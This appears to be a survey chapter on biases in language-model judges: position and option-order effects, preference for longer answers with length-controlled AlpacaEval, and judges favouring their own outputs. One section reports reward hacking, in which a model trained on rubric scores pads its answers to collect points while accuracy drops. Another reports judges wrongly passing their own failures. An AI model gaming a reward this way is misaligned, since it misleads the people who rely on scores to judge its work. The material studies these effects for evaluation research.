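The three common remedies for position bias have different effects. Suppose one answer is slightly better than another, so that an unbiased judge would give it a 60% chance of being better. The actual judge favours the first position so strongly that, when two answers are equally good, it gives the first a 90% chance of being better (odds of nine to one). For this pair, it gives the better answer a probability of 0.93 when that answer comes first and 0.14 when it comes second.

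The remedy that takes the least compute is to put the answers in random order and ask the judge once. A judge that always picks the first answer would then choose the better one half the time. Neither answer has an advantage on average, but each single verdict is still unreliable. Random order is therefore useful only for averages over many comparisons, and only if the quality of the answers changes some of the verdicts.

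A more cautious remedy is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and declare a tie when the verdicts disagree, as Zheng and colleagues did in their main experiments. This prevents an answer from winning because of its position, but with this judge, nearly every close pair would be a tie.

The third remedy is to average the probabilities over both orders. This can pick a winner when counting verdicts gives a tie. The average here is 0.54, so the better answer wins.

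Averaging over both orders changed the typed decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points compared with asking once, and only Tev1's gain was clearly more than chance. Like the tie rule, averaging requires twice as many judge calls. Its main benefit is that neither answer gains from its position, even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

Soumik tested the tie rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and found that it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. Combining the rule with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash, to 71.0%, and by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%. Flash cost about a fifteenth as much as Claude per comparison. Removing a preference for one position probably explains only part of these gains, because the rule also produces more ties, which counted as correct whenever people had called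 a tie. For Claude, step-by-step reasoning in a single call raised agreement by 7.3 points on its own.

Giving the judge worked examples is another option. In 2023, three examples raised GPT-4's consistency on the nearly equal pairs from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive.

Averaging over both orders removes the lean towards one position but doesn't make a biased judge as good as an unbiased one. In the example, the better answer's probability came out at 0.54 instead of 0.60. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show how large this loss is. Let $D$ be the judge's probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its probability of choosing the second. After averaging, the judge's response to small differences in quality, measured in log-odds, shrinks by a factor of about

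$$1 - D^2$$

For the judge in the example, $D$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it keeps about 36% of its sensitivity. In real data, averaging over both orders left Llama 4 Scout with 54% of the sensitivity it had when a statistical model accounted for order. Gemma 3n kept 71%.

A judge may seem unable to tell good answers from bad ones when its main problem is that their order affects its verdicts. This matters when people combine several judges and give less weight to the less sensitive ones. On three of four datasets, accounting for order changed which judges Liu, Liu and colleagues would have dropped as the least sensitive. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1 to first place, which matches the ranking from human votes. Estimating the effect of order requires knowing which answer came first, so evaluators should record that with every verdict.

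### Order when there is only one answer

A judge that rates a single answer still reads a list of possible ratings. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether the order of that list affects its rating. They gave six open-weight judges a rubric that described each rating from 1 to 5, and listed the ratings in ten different orders. Five were rotations of 1-2-3-4-5, such as 2-3-4-5-1, and the other five were rotations of 5-4-3-2-1.

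Each rating then appears exactly twice in each position. If a judge believes that a summary deserves a 4 and always finds the 4 in the list, it will choose each position in two of the ten runs, or 20% of the time. This is true for any rating, so a departure from 20% shows a preference for a position, even if most of the texts deserve the same rating. On SummEval, the results were:

| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option | Top summary changed |
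|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 33% |

GPT-OSS 20B is biased towards the first option, Gemma 3 27B is strongly biased towards the last, and GPT-OSS 120B has almost no order bias. The judges received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

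The last column shows how often the best of four summaries changed when Xu and colleagues averaged the ratings over the ten orders instead of using the normal order ten times. It changed on 15% to 41% of prompts over three datasets. A preference for certain positions probably isn't the main reason, since GPT-OSS 120B has hardly any such preference and its top choice changed more often than Gemma 3 27B's. The judges ran at temperature 0, so with a fixed order they would give nearly the same whole number ten times, and many summaries would tie. Averaging over different orders breaks these ties, which can change the winner even if the judge has no overall preference for any position.

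The order of the criteria also matters when one prompt asks for ratings on several. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria in the same way and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. For example, when the criterion of how engaging a story was came first in the list, Qwen3.5 9B rated it 0.52 points above its average for that criterion, and when it came fourth, 0.25 points below. The largest difference between two positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Rating each criterion in a separate call, as Autorubric does, avoids this problem.

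Changing the prompt did little to remove the preference for certain rating options. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made the preference about 20% stronger, and having the judge check its work step by step made it only 8% weaker. Including two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, helped most, reducing the preference by about a third. Changing the temperature didn't help. Using nine levels instead of five made the preference stronger in five of the six judges.

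Averaging over even a few different orders works better. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in correlation with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Ten repeats in the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as the exact rotation, so the positions don't need to be perfectly balanced. The improvement was largest for judges with a strong preference. For GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation on SummEval was 0.083 higher than with ten readings in the normal order, but for several other combinations of judge and dataset the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues tested no leading commercial models, so how strongly the order of rating options affects those is unclear.

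## Preference for longer answers

Length, unlike position, can make an answer better, because a longer answer may include a fact, a warning or an example that the reader needs. Verbosity bias is a preference for length that the added content doesn't justify.

Three versions of a reply about the white flakes in a kettle illustrate the difference:

- **Original:** "The flakes are limescale, a harmless deposit from hard water. To remove them, fill the kettle with equal parts vinegar and water, leave it for an hour and rinse."
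- **Padded:** the original, followed by "In other words, hard water has left some limescale behind, it won't do you any harm, and vinegar will dissolve it within the hour."
- **Extended:** the original, followed by "Boil a full kettle of fresh water afterwards and throw it away, or your next few cups of tea will taste of vinegar."

The extended and padded versions are almost the same length. Preferring the extended version to the original is justified, but preferring the padded version to the original is verbosity bias. A test that compares only the original and the extended version can't detect this bias, because biased and unbiased judges make the same choice. A correlation between length and score can't detect it either, since good answers are often longer.

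### Preference or quality?

People tend to prefer longer answers too. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed baseline. Its developers originally did not control for length because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed, according to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024).

Whether that was reasonable depends on what the judge is for. A judge meant to predict which chatbot users will choose should share their taste for length. But agreement with people is a poor test of whether a judge can find the better answer, because the judge and the people may make the same mistake. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives an example from the labels used to check judges. One answer was a suitable title for an article, as the user had requested. The other included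 a title among unrelated instructions, poems and another essay prompt. Both answers were labelled 10 points, so a judge that gave the rambling one a lower score would be counted as less accurate.

Even a judge meant to predict human preference can reward length more than people do. Developers can then raise their chatbots' scores by making answers longer, without pleasing users to the same extent. Dubois and colleagues say this became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard.

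### The repeated-list test of 2023

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by padding answers with repetition. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer as better.

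Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). The gap is too large to be chance, but with so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The test also used only one, fairly obvious kind of padding, a list repeated in full. A judge that passes this test might still give a higher score to an answer with a vague extra paragraph.

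### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik's study of bias remedies, published in April 2026, used subtler padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, and expanded versions, averaging 178 words, that were supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, so Soumik measured verbosity bias as the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one. A score of 1 means the judge always picks the longer answer.

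Another 25 pairs tested whether judges prefer a longer answer when the extra length is useful. Each pair had a thorough answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to roughly 40% of that length. The longer answer was more complete, so a judge should choose it.

The table gives the results for a plain prompt, for a prompt that required step-by-step reasoning, and for the combined remedy, which uses reasoning, a rubric and both orders of the answers:

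| Judge | Bias, plain | Bias, reasoning | Bias, combined | Chose complete answer, plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |

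With the plain prompt, Llama and Gemini Pro clearly favoured longer answers. Flash probably did too, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence that it penalises filler. All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer, but a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%, so this result doesn't rule out length bias.

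The remedies mostly made the preference for length stronger. The average score over the five judges rose from 0.18 with the plain prompt to 0.30 with reasoning and 0.33 with the combined remedy. The only score that fell was Gemini Pro's with the combined remedy. Swapping the order of the answers changed the scores by at most 0.16, as expected, since swapping doesn't change their lengths.

One possible reason is that reasoning discourages ties. On MT-Bench, reasoning cut the share of ties in Claude's verdicts from 24% to 4%, and a judge that doesn't declare a tie between an answer and its padded version has to pick one. The rubric in the combined remedy may also contribute, since its five criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning but not brevity. Yet the combined remedy raised three judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench, so better overall agreement doesn't guarantee less verbosity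 bias.

The test has some weaknesses. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik counted verdicts by actual length, so in those pairs a vote for the original counted as a vote for the longer answer. Some of the elaboration may also have been helpful, and Soumik compared the judges with human readers only on formatting. The judges are also models from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen and colleagues found that language models from 2026 penalize padding even on the better answer, which suggests that newer judges may err in the opposite direction.

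### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

If a judge's preference for longer answers can't be removed, one can try to correct the scores for it afterwards. The best-known method is the one Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a chatbot's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the chatbot's is better. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate.

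This win rate was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%.

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from several factors. For chatbot $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the chatbot wins is

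$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the general difference between the two models. The last part allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others.

The middle part is the length term, where $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995. The flattening reflects the assumption that going from short to medium matters more than going from long to very long. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects this chatbot's chances.

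Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the chatbots together. They then keep those estimates fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each chatbot, so that adding a new chatbot to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores.

Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.21)$, or 55%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the chatbot was ahead only because its answer was longer.

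The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate, as these win rates in percent show:

| Chatbot | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

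Correcting for length also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A chatbot from Snorkel with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell eight places.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

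### Does the correction remove quality too?

The main objection to length control is that it also removes credit for quality that comes with length. The regression includes an answer's length but no measure of whether the extra words are useful or padding. Suppose a chatbot writes its longest answers on the topics it handles best, and wins there because those answers contain more useful information. The regression will attribute some of those wins to length, and setting the length term to zero will remove them from the chatbot's score.

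*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports the objection. It splits the win rate into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass" is the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected verdicts by changing the information mass. If so, length control removes some of the credit for information that readers may well want.

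Dubois and colleagues reply that they want to isolate the direct effect of the model's quality from its indirect effect through length. They acknowledge that this assumes the goal is to compare answers as if they had the same length. They also argue that the corrected ranking agrees better with human votes. If the correction removed more quality than bias, agreement should have fallen.

This reply is convincing for the leaderboard as a whole, especially because Arena voters probably like long answers themselves, so the judge seems to have rewarded length even more than they did. It is less convincing for an individual chatbot, whose longer answers might deserve to win. Even in the table's corrected scores, GPT-4 Turbo loses about 8 points when told to be concise, which could be remaining bias or a fair penalty for leaving things out.

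A developer could exploit a length correction by cutting a chatbot's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their failure to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, a simple correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large length coefficients, which makes the regression attribute failure to the model before length. This lowered the manipulated win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure, and hardly affected honest entries.

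### Ratings of single answers

The evidence for verbosity bias is more mixed when judges rate one answer at a time. In Tiwari's study of 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model, the correlation between length and score was 0.16 for people, 0.09 for Llama 3 8B and −0.11 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither judge favored length more than people did, and adjusting for length changed the correlation between each judge's scores and people's scores by less than 0.03. But half of the answers were at most 77 characters long, so the study is weak evidence of how these judges treat long-winded ones.

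*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows that a correlation between length and score can be misleading evidence of a strong bias toward longer answers. Six configurations of two models answered 24 questions from Taiwanese exams, then graded all the answers with a rubric. Within a typical question, longer answers scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. However, Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, and both models averaged about 0.87 of full marks. With both set to high reasoning effort, Luna's shorter answers scored 0.055 higher.

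Lin concludes that the judges gave higher scores for completeness, and that length correlates with completeness only among answers to the same question. This is plausible, but the two models differ in more than length, so a bonus for length could have made up for slightly weaker answers. The rubrics also included an official answer for 16 of the 24 questions, and a judge without one may have to rely more on superficial features.

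*One Bias After Another* tested models that are even more like pure raters. Reward models give an answer a single score, usually for training another model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The table shows the percentages before and after a correction for length:

| Reward model | Correct one concise | Correct one verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
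|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has the usual bias towards longer answers. The other four do better when the correct solution is the concise one, so they seem to penalise length, and the correction helps them most when the correct solution is the longer one. Once the correction removed DeBERTa's bias, it did no better than guessing, because its apparent skill on verbose solutions had come from their length.

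### Why rubrics can reward longer answers

A rubric can favour length even if the judge applies it perfectly. When every criterion is whether the answer contains something, extra text can raise the score but never lower it, so the safest way to score well is to mention everything.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical questions, using scores from a strong model that judged its answers against yes-or-no criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of criteria met, weighted by points, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that required the answer to contain something. It fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria that required the answer to avoid something, such as errors or invented details.

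When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, length correlated at 0.53 with meeting the first kind of criterion and at about zero with meeting the second. The first kind carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight and the second 8.6%. Length and scores both rose during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that the extra text raised the scores, but that explanation fits how the rubrics work.

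Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric gave the trained model's longer answers 1.1 points more for completeness, but 0.9 less for factual correctness and 2.9 less for conciseness. These judges were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short and accurate one, which favours the original model, but the drop in factual correctness would still worry most readers.

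Negative criteria discourage length only when the added text does something that the rubric's author thought to penalise. Under the kettle rubric from earlier, a reply that recommends every cleaner it can think of may earn all 10 points, but it loses 8 for including bleach. The rubric has no criterion against repetition, so a reply that makes each good point three times loses nothing.

HealthBench uses negative points and gives 22.5% of its weight to criteria about avoiding something. The trained model's longer answers still raised its HealthBench score from 0.21 to 0.31, while the rubric-free judges' overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. On the original medical questions, that rating had fallen from 4.91 to 3.89. The smaller drop on HealthBench might mean that its more balanced rubrics track quality better, but the questions also differed and the answers' length had increased less.

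Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer length was 683 tokens before training, 425 after training on rubrics written by people, and 364 after training on the study's own, more general rubrics. *Health-SCORE* warns that short answers can still exploit a rubric, for example by following a template.

### Limits on length

A more direct remedy is to penalize length. HealthBench Professional, a newer version of the benchmark, deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. An answer of 5,778 characters, the average for Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model, would lose about 11 points. Repetition then lowers the score without anyone having to write a criterion against it. But an answer that needs 4,000 characters to be safe also loses about 6 points, so the objection to length control applies here too.

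Making answers shorter doesn't necessarily make them better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes length as "the vehicle, not the cause" of the harm from training on rubrics. A variant whose answers were 42% shorter was rated no more appropriate. Even when all answers had the same limit of 2,048 tokens, a model trained on criteria grouped into a structured whole beat one trained on the usual sum of points in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science. A length limit can stop a model from gaining points by writing ever longer answers, but the model may still fill the allowed length with whatever earns points.

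## Preference for the judge's own answers

Self-preference bias means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, beyond any general leniency. It matters because developers often use one of the models under test as the judge, or train a model on its own ratings. The prompt usually doesn't identify an answer's author, so the bias has to come from the text itself.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of its own replies and 70% of another model's. To interpret this gap, we need experts to grade the same replies. If they also pass 90% and 70%, the judge's replies are better. If they pass 80% and 60%, the judge is lenient toward both models by 10 points. If they pass 80% and 70%, the judge overrates only its own replies.

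A judge that overrates its own answers might overrate answers from its developer's other models just as much. That would be family preference, a bias towards related models in general. Separating it from self-preference requires answers from related and unrelated models and an independent measure of quality.

### Win rates on MT-Bench and G-Eval's summaries

The share of comparisons a judge awards to itself can't separate these. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared the judges' win rates on MT-Bench with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the judges were biased towards themselves.

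Comparing the judge's verdicts with human votes accounts for GPT-4's answers being better, but it doesn't rule out a broader bias. A judge that favors long answers more than people do will overrate every model that writes them, which may include itself.

Liu and colleagues reported a similar worry about G-Eval. They had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5 that human raters had already compared. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores, even where the raters preferred the human-written one. But the raters barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 also wasn't scoring its own work, so the result could at most show a preference for a related model or for machine-written text.

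### Human votes, right answers and a control

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed measuring this bias as how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. On public votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second. The difference, 0.520, was the largest among eight models.

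A judge that is always right could score even higher on this measure, because when one model's answers are nearly always better, many of the votes against it are mistakes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Suppose that its answer is really better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and that people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. They will then prefer GPT-4's answer in 860 pairs and be right in 855 of them, and prefer the other answer in 140 pairs and be right in only 45. A judge that is always right would agree with people 99% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second, for a "bias" of 0.67.

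*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers instead of human votes, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time, so most of its preference for itself was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

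The 86% isn't necessarily self-preference either, because a judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's. They then measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

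In the rerun of the mathematics test, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% probability of being better, and other models' wrong answers 34%. That leaves 20 percentage points of self-preference, measured on only 20 questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 28% and 30%, which leaves no self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons from reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

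Some self-preference clearly remained, especially in the larger Qwen models and on general-knowledge questions. Some control answers were less obviously wrong than the judge's own, but using only control answers with the same wrong result led to similar conclusions. Nearly all the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the 10.4% may not hold for newer ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 questions, and a pair counted as equal if the two answers' average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of 20 other models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer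 in both orders when other models had written the pair.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured theirs, so self-preference is not universal among language models. These counts are less certain than they look, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, and many pairs treated as equal may not have been.

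The baseline can't remove preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues also argue that it does. It includes every pair in both orders, so if a judge always chooses the longer of two answers, the baseline is 50% whatever the answers are like. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still appear to favour its own. A judge whose preferences differ from GPT-5's and Gemini's could appear to mark its own answers down.

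### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues studied whether yes-or-no criteria prevent the bias. They used twelve models from five families, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both to write answers and to judge them. Their measure considers only criteria that an answer really fails, and counts how often the judge wrongly passes them. If $O(J,G)$ is the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly passes, the ratio is

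$$\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{G \in S} O(J,G)}$$

where $S$ is the set of models from other families. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failed criteria and 4% of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.5. A much more lenient judge with rates of 60% and 40% has the same ratio. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Software can check the criteria in two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has instructions such as using no commas. LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each of 5,685 unit tests became a criterion, so the judge had to decide whether a program would pass it. HealthBench has no such check, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large judges, one from each family, instead.

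On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. One of the clearer cases was Qwen3 235B, which wrongly passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 1.30. GPT-5 had a higher ratio, 1.47, but it had failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed 7 of them, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.48 to 2.53.

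The other two benchmarks provide much more data. This table gives the percentages of failed criteria that six of the judges wrongly passed:

| Judge | Code: own | Code: unrelated | Code: ratio | Health: own | Health: unrelated | Health: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.97 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.93 |
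| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.34 | 17.0 | 24.1 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.03 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38%) but only a small share of others', which gives it a ratio of 20 on code. The ratio alone doesn't show how often a judge is wrong. A judge that wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of others' would also have a ratio of 20, though it would rarely be wrong.

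The ratio can also be small when the difference between the two rates is large. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own failures at a rate 20 percentage points higher than it did unrelated models' failures, but its ratio is only 1.34. A judge that passes 58% of unrelated models' failures can't have a ratio above about 1.7. Reporting both rates alongside the ratio is therefore worthwhile.

The effect on GPT-5's total score is smaller than either figure suggests, because GPT-5 failed so few tests. Its 128 wrong passes add about 2.3 points to its own pass rate, while its wrong passes for the average unrelated model add about 0.4 points. The effect could still change the order of two closely matched models.

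GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot than those of weaker models. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest. They also compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-OSS 120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B. Difficulty therefore probably explains part of GPT-5's ratio of 20, but a strong preference remains.

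Much of that preference could come from a model making the same error when it answers and when it judges. If GPT-5 is wrong about how a function works, it may write faulty code and then approve it for the same reason. This counts as self-preference, because the judge overrates its own work more than other models' work, but the judge doesn't need to recognise its own writing.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than the majority verdict did, after correction for its general leniency, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. These figures are less secure because the standard is itself a vote of language models, and GPT-5 may be right in some cases that count against it. But the vote also included a judge from each family, and leaving out the judge's own family raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS 120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

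Comparing a judge only with models of similar quality lowered some of the HealthBench ratios. GPT-5's fell to 1.38 and Qwen3 235B's to 0.95, so that Qwen model's apparent self-preference may have come from its answers being harder to fault. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals and communication, though the size of those effects is very uncertain.

On IFEval, judges favoured their own answers considerably more when they compared two answers than when they checked each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Asking for a single score kept this bias about as low as using the list. Pombal and colleagues suggest that having a second answer to compare makes it easier for a judge to identify its own. They compared these methods only on open-weight judges, so the difference may not extend to GPT-5 or Claude.

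### Preference for related models

GPT-5 also favored a related model, GPT-OSS 120B. It wrongly marked as passed about 22% of the code tests that model failed, twelve times the rate for unrelated models. On HealthBench, however, the Llama judges graded Llama answers more strictly than other answers.

A judge's preference for its own model family is easy to mismeasure in pairwise judging. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older open-weight families compared answers from those same families, but never their own. Each comparison gave one point to the winner, or half a point to each answer if swapping the order changed the verdict. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average of 0.62 points and other families' answers 0.46. The Yi judge gave Yi answers and other families' answers 0.50 each. These averages make the Qwen judge look biased and the Yi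 judge look unbiased.

But Qwen's answers were better. Judges from the other families gave them 0.54 points on average, compared with 0.42 for Yi's. Qwen and Yi therefore each got about 0.08 points more from their own judge than from the other judges. The right comparison keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. By this measure, all four families scored higher with their own judge, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma.

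Differences in quality don't seem to explain this advantage, because the estimated effect hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs. However, the models were poor judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons, and where two human raters agreed on a verdict, the panel matched it only 57% of the time. A stronger judge might have less of this bias, although GPT-5's results on code are a reason not to assume so.

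### Why would a judge favour its own answers?

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that the better a model was at identifying its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. Pombal and colleagues found something similar with nine open-weight judges on LiveCodeBench. The overall ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

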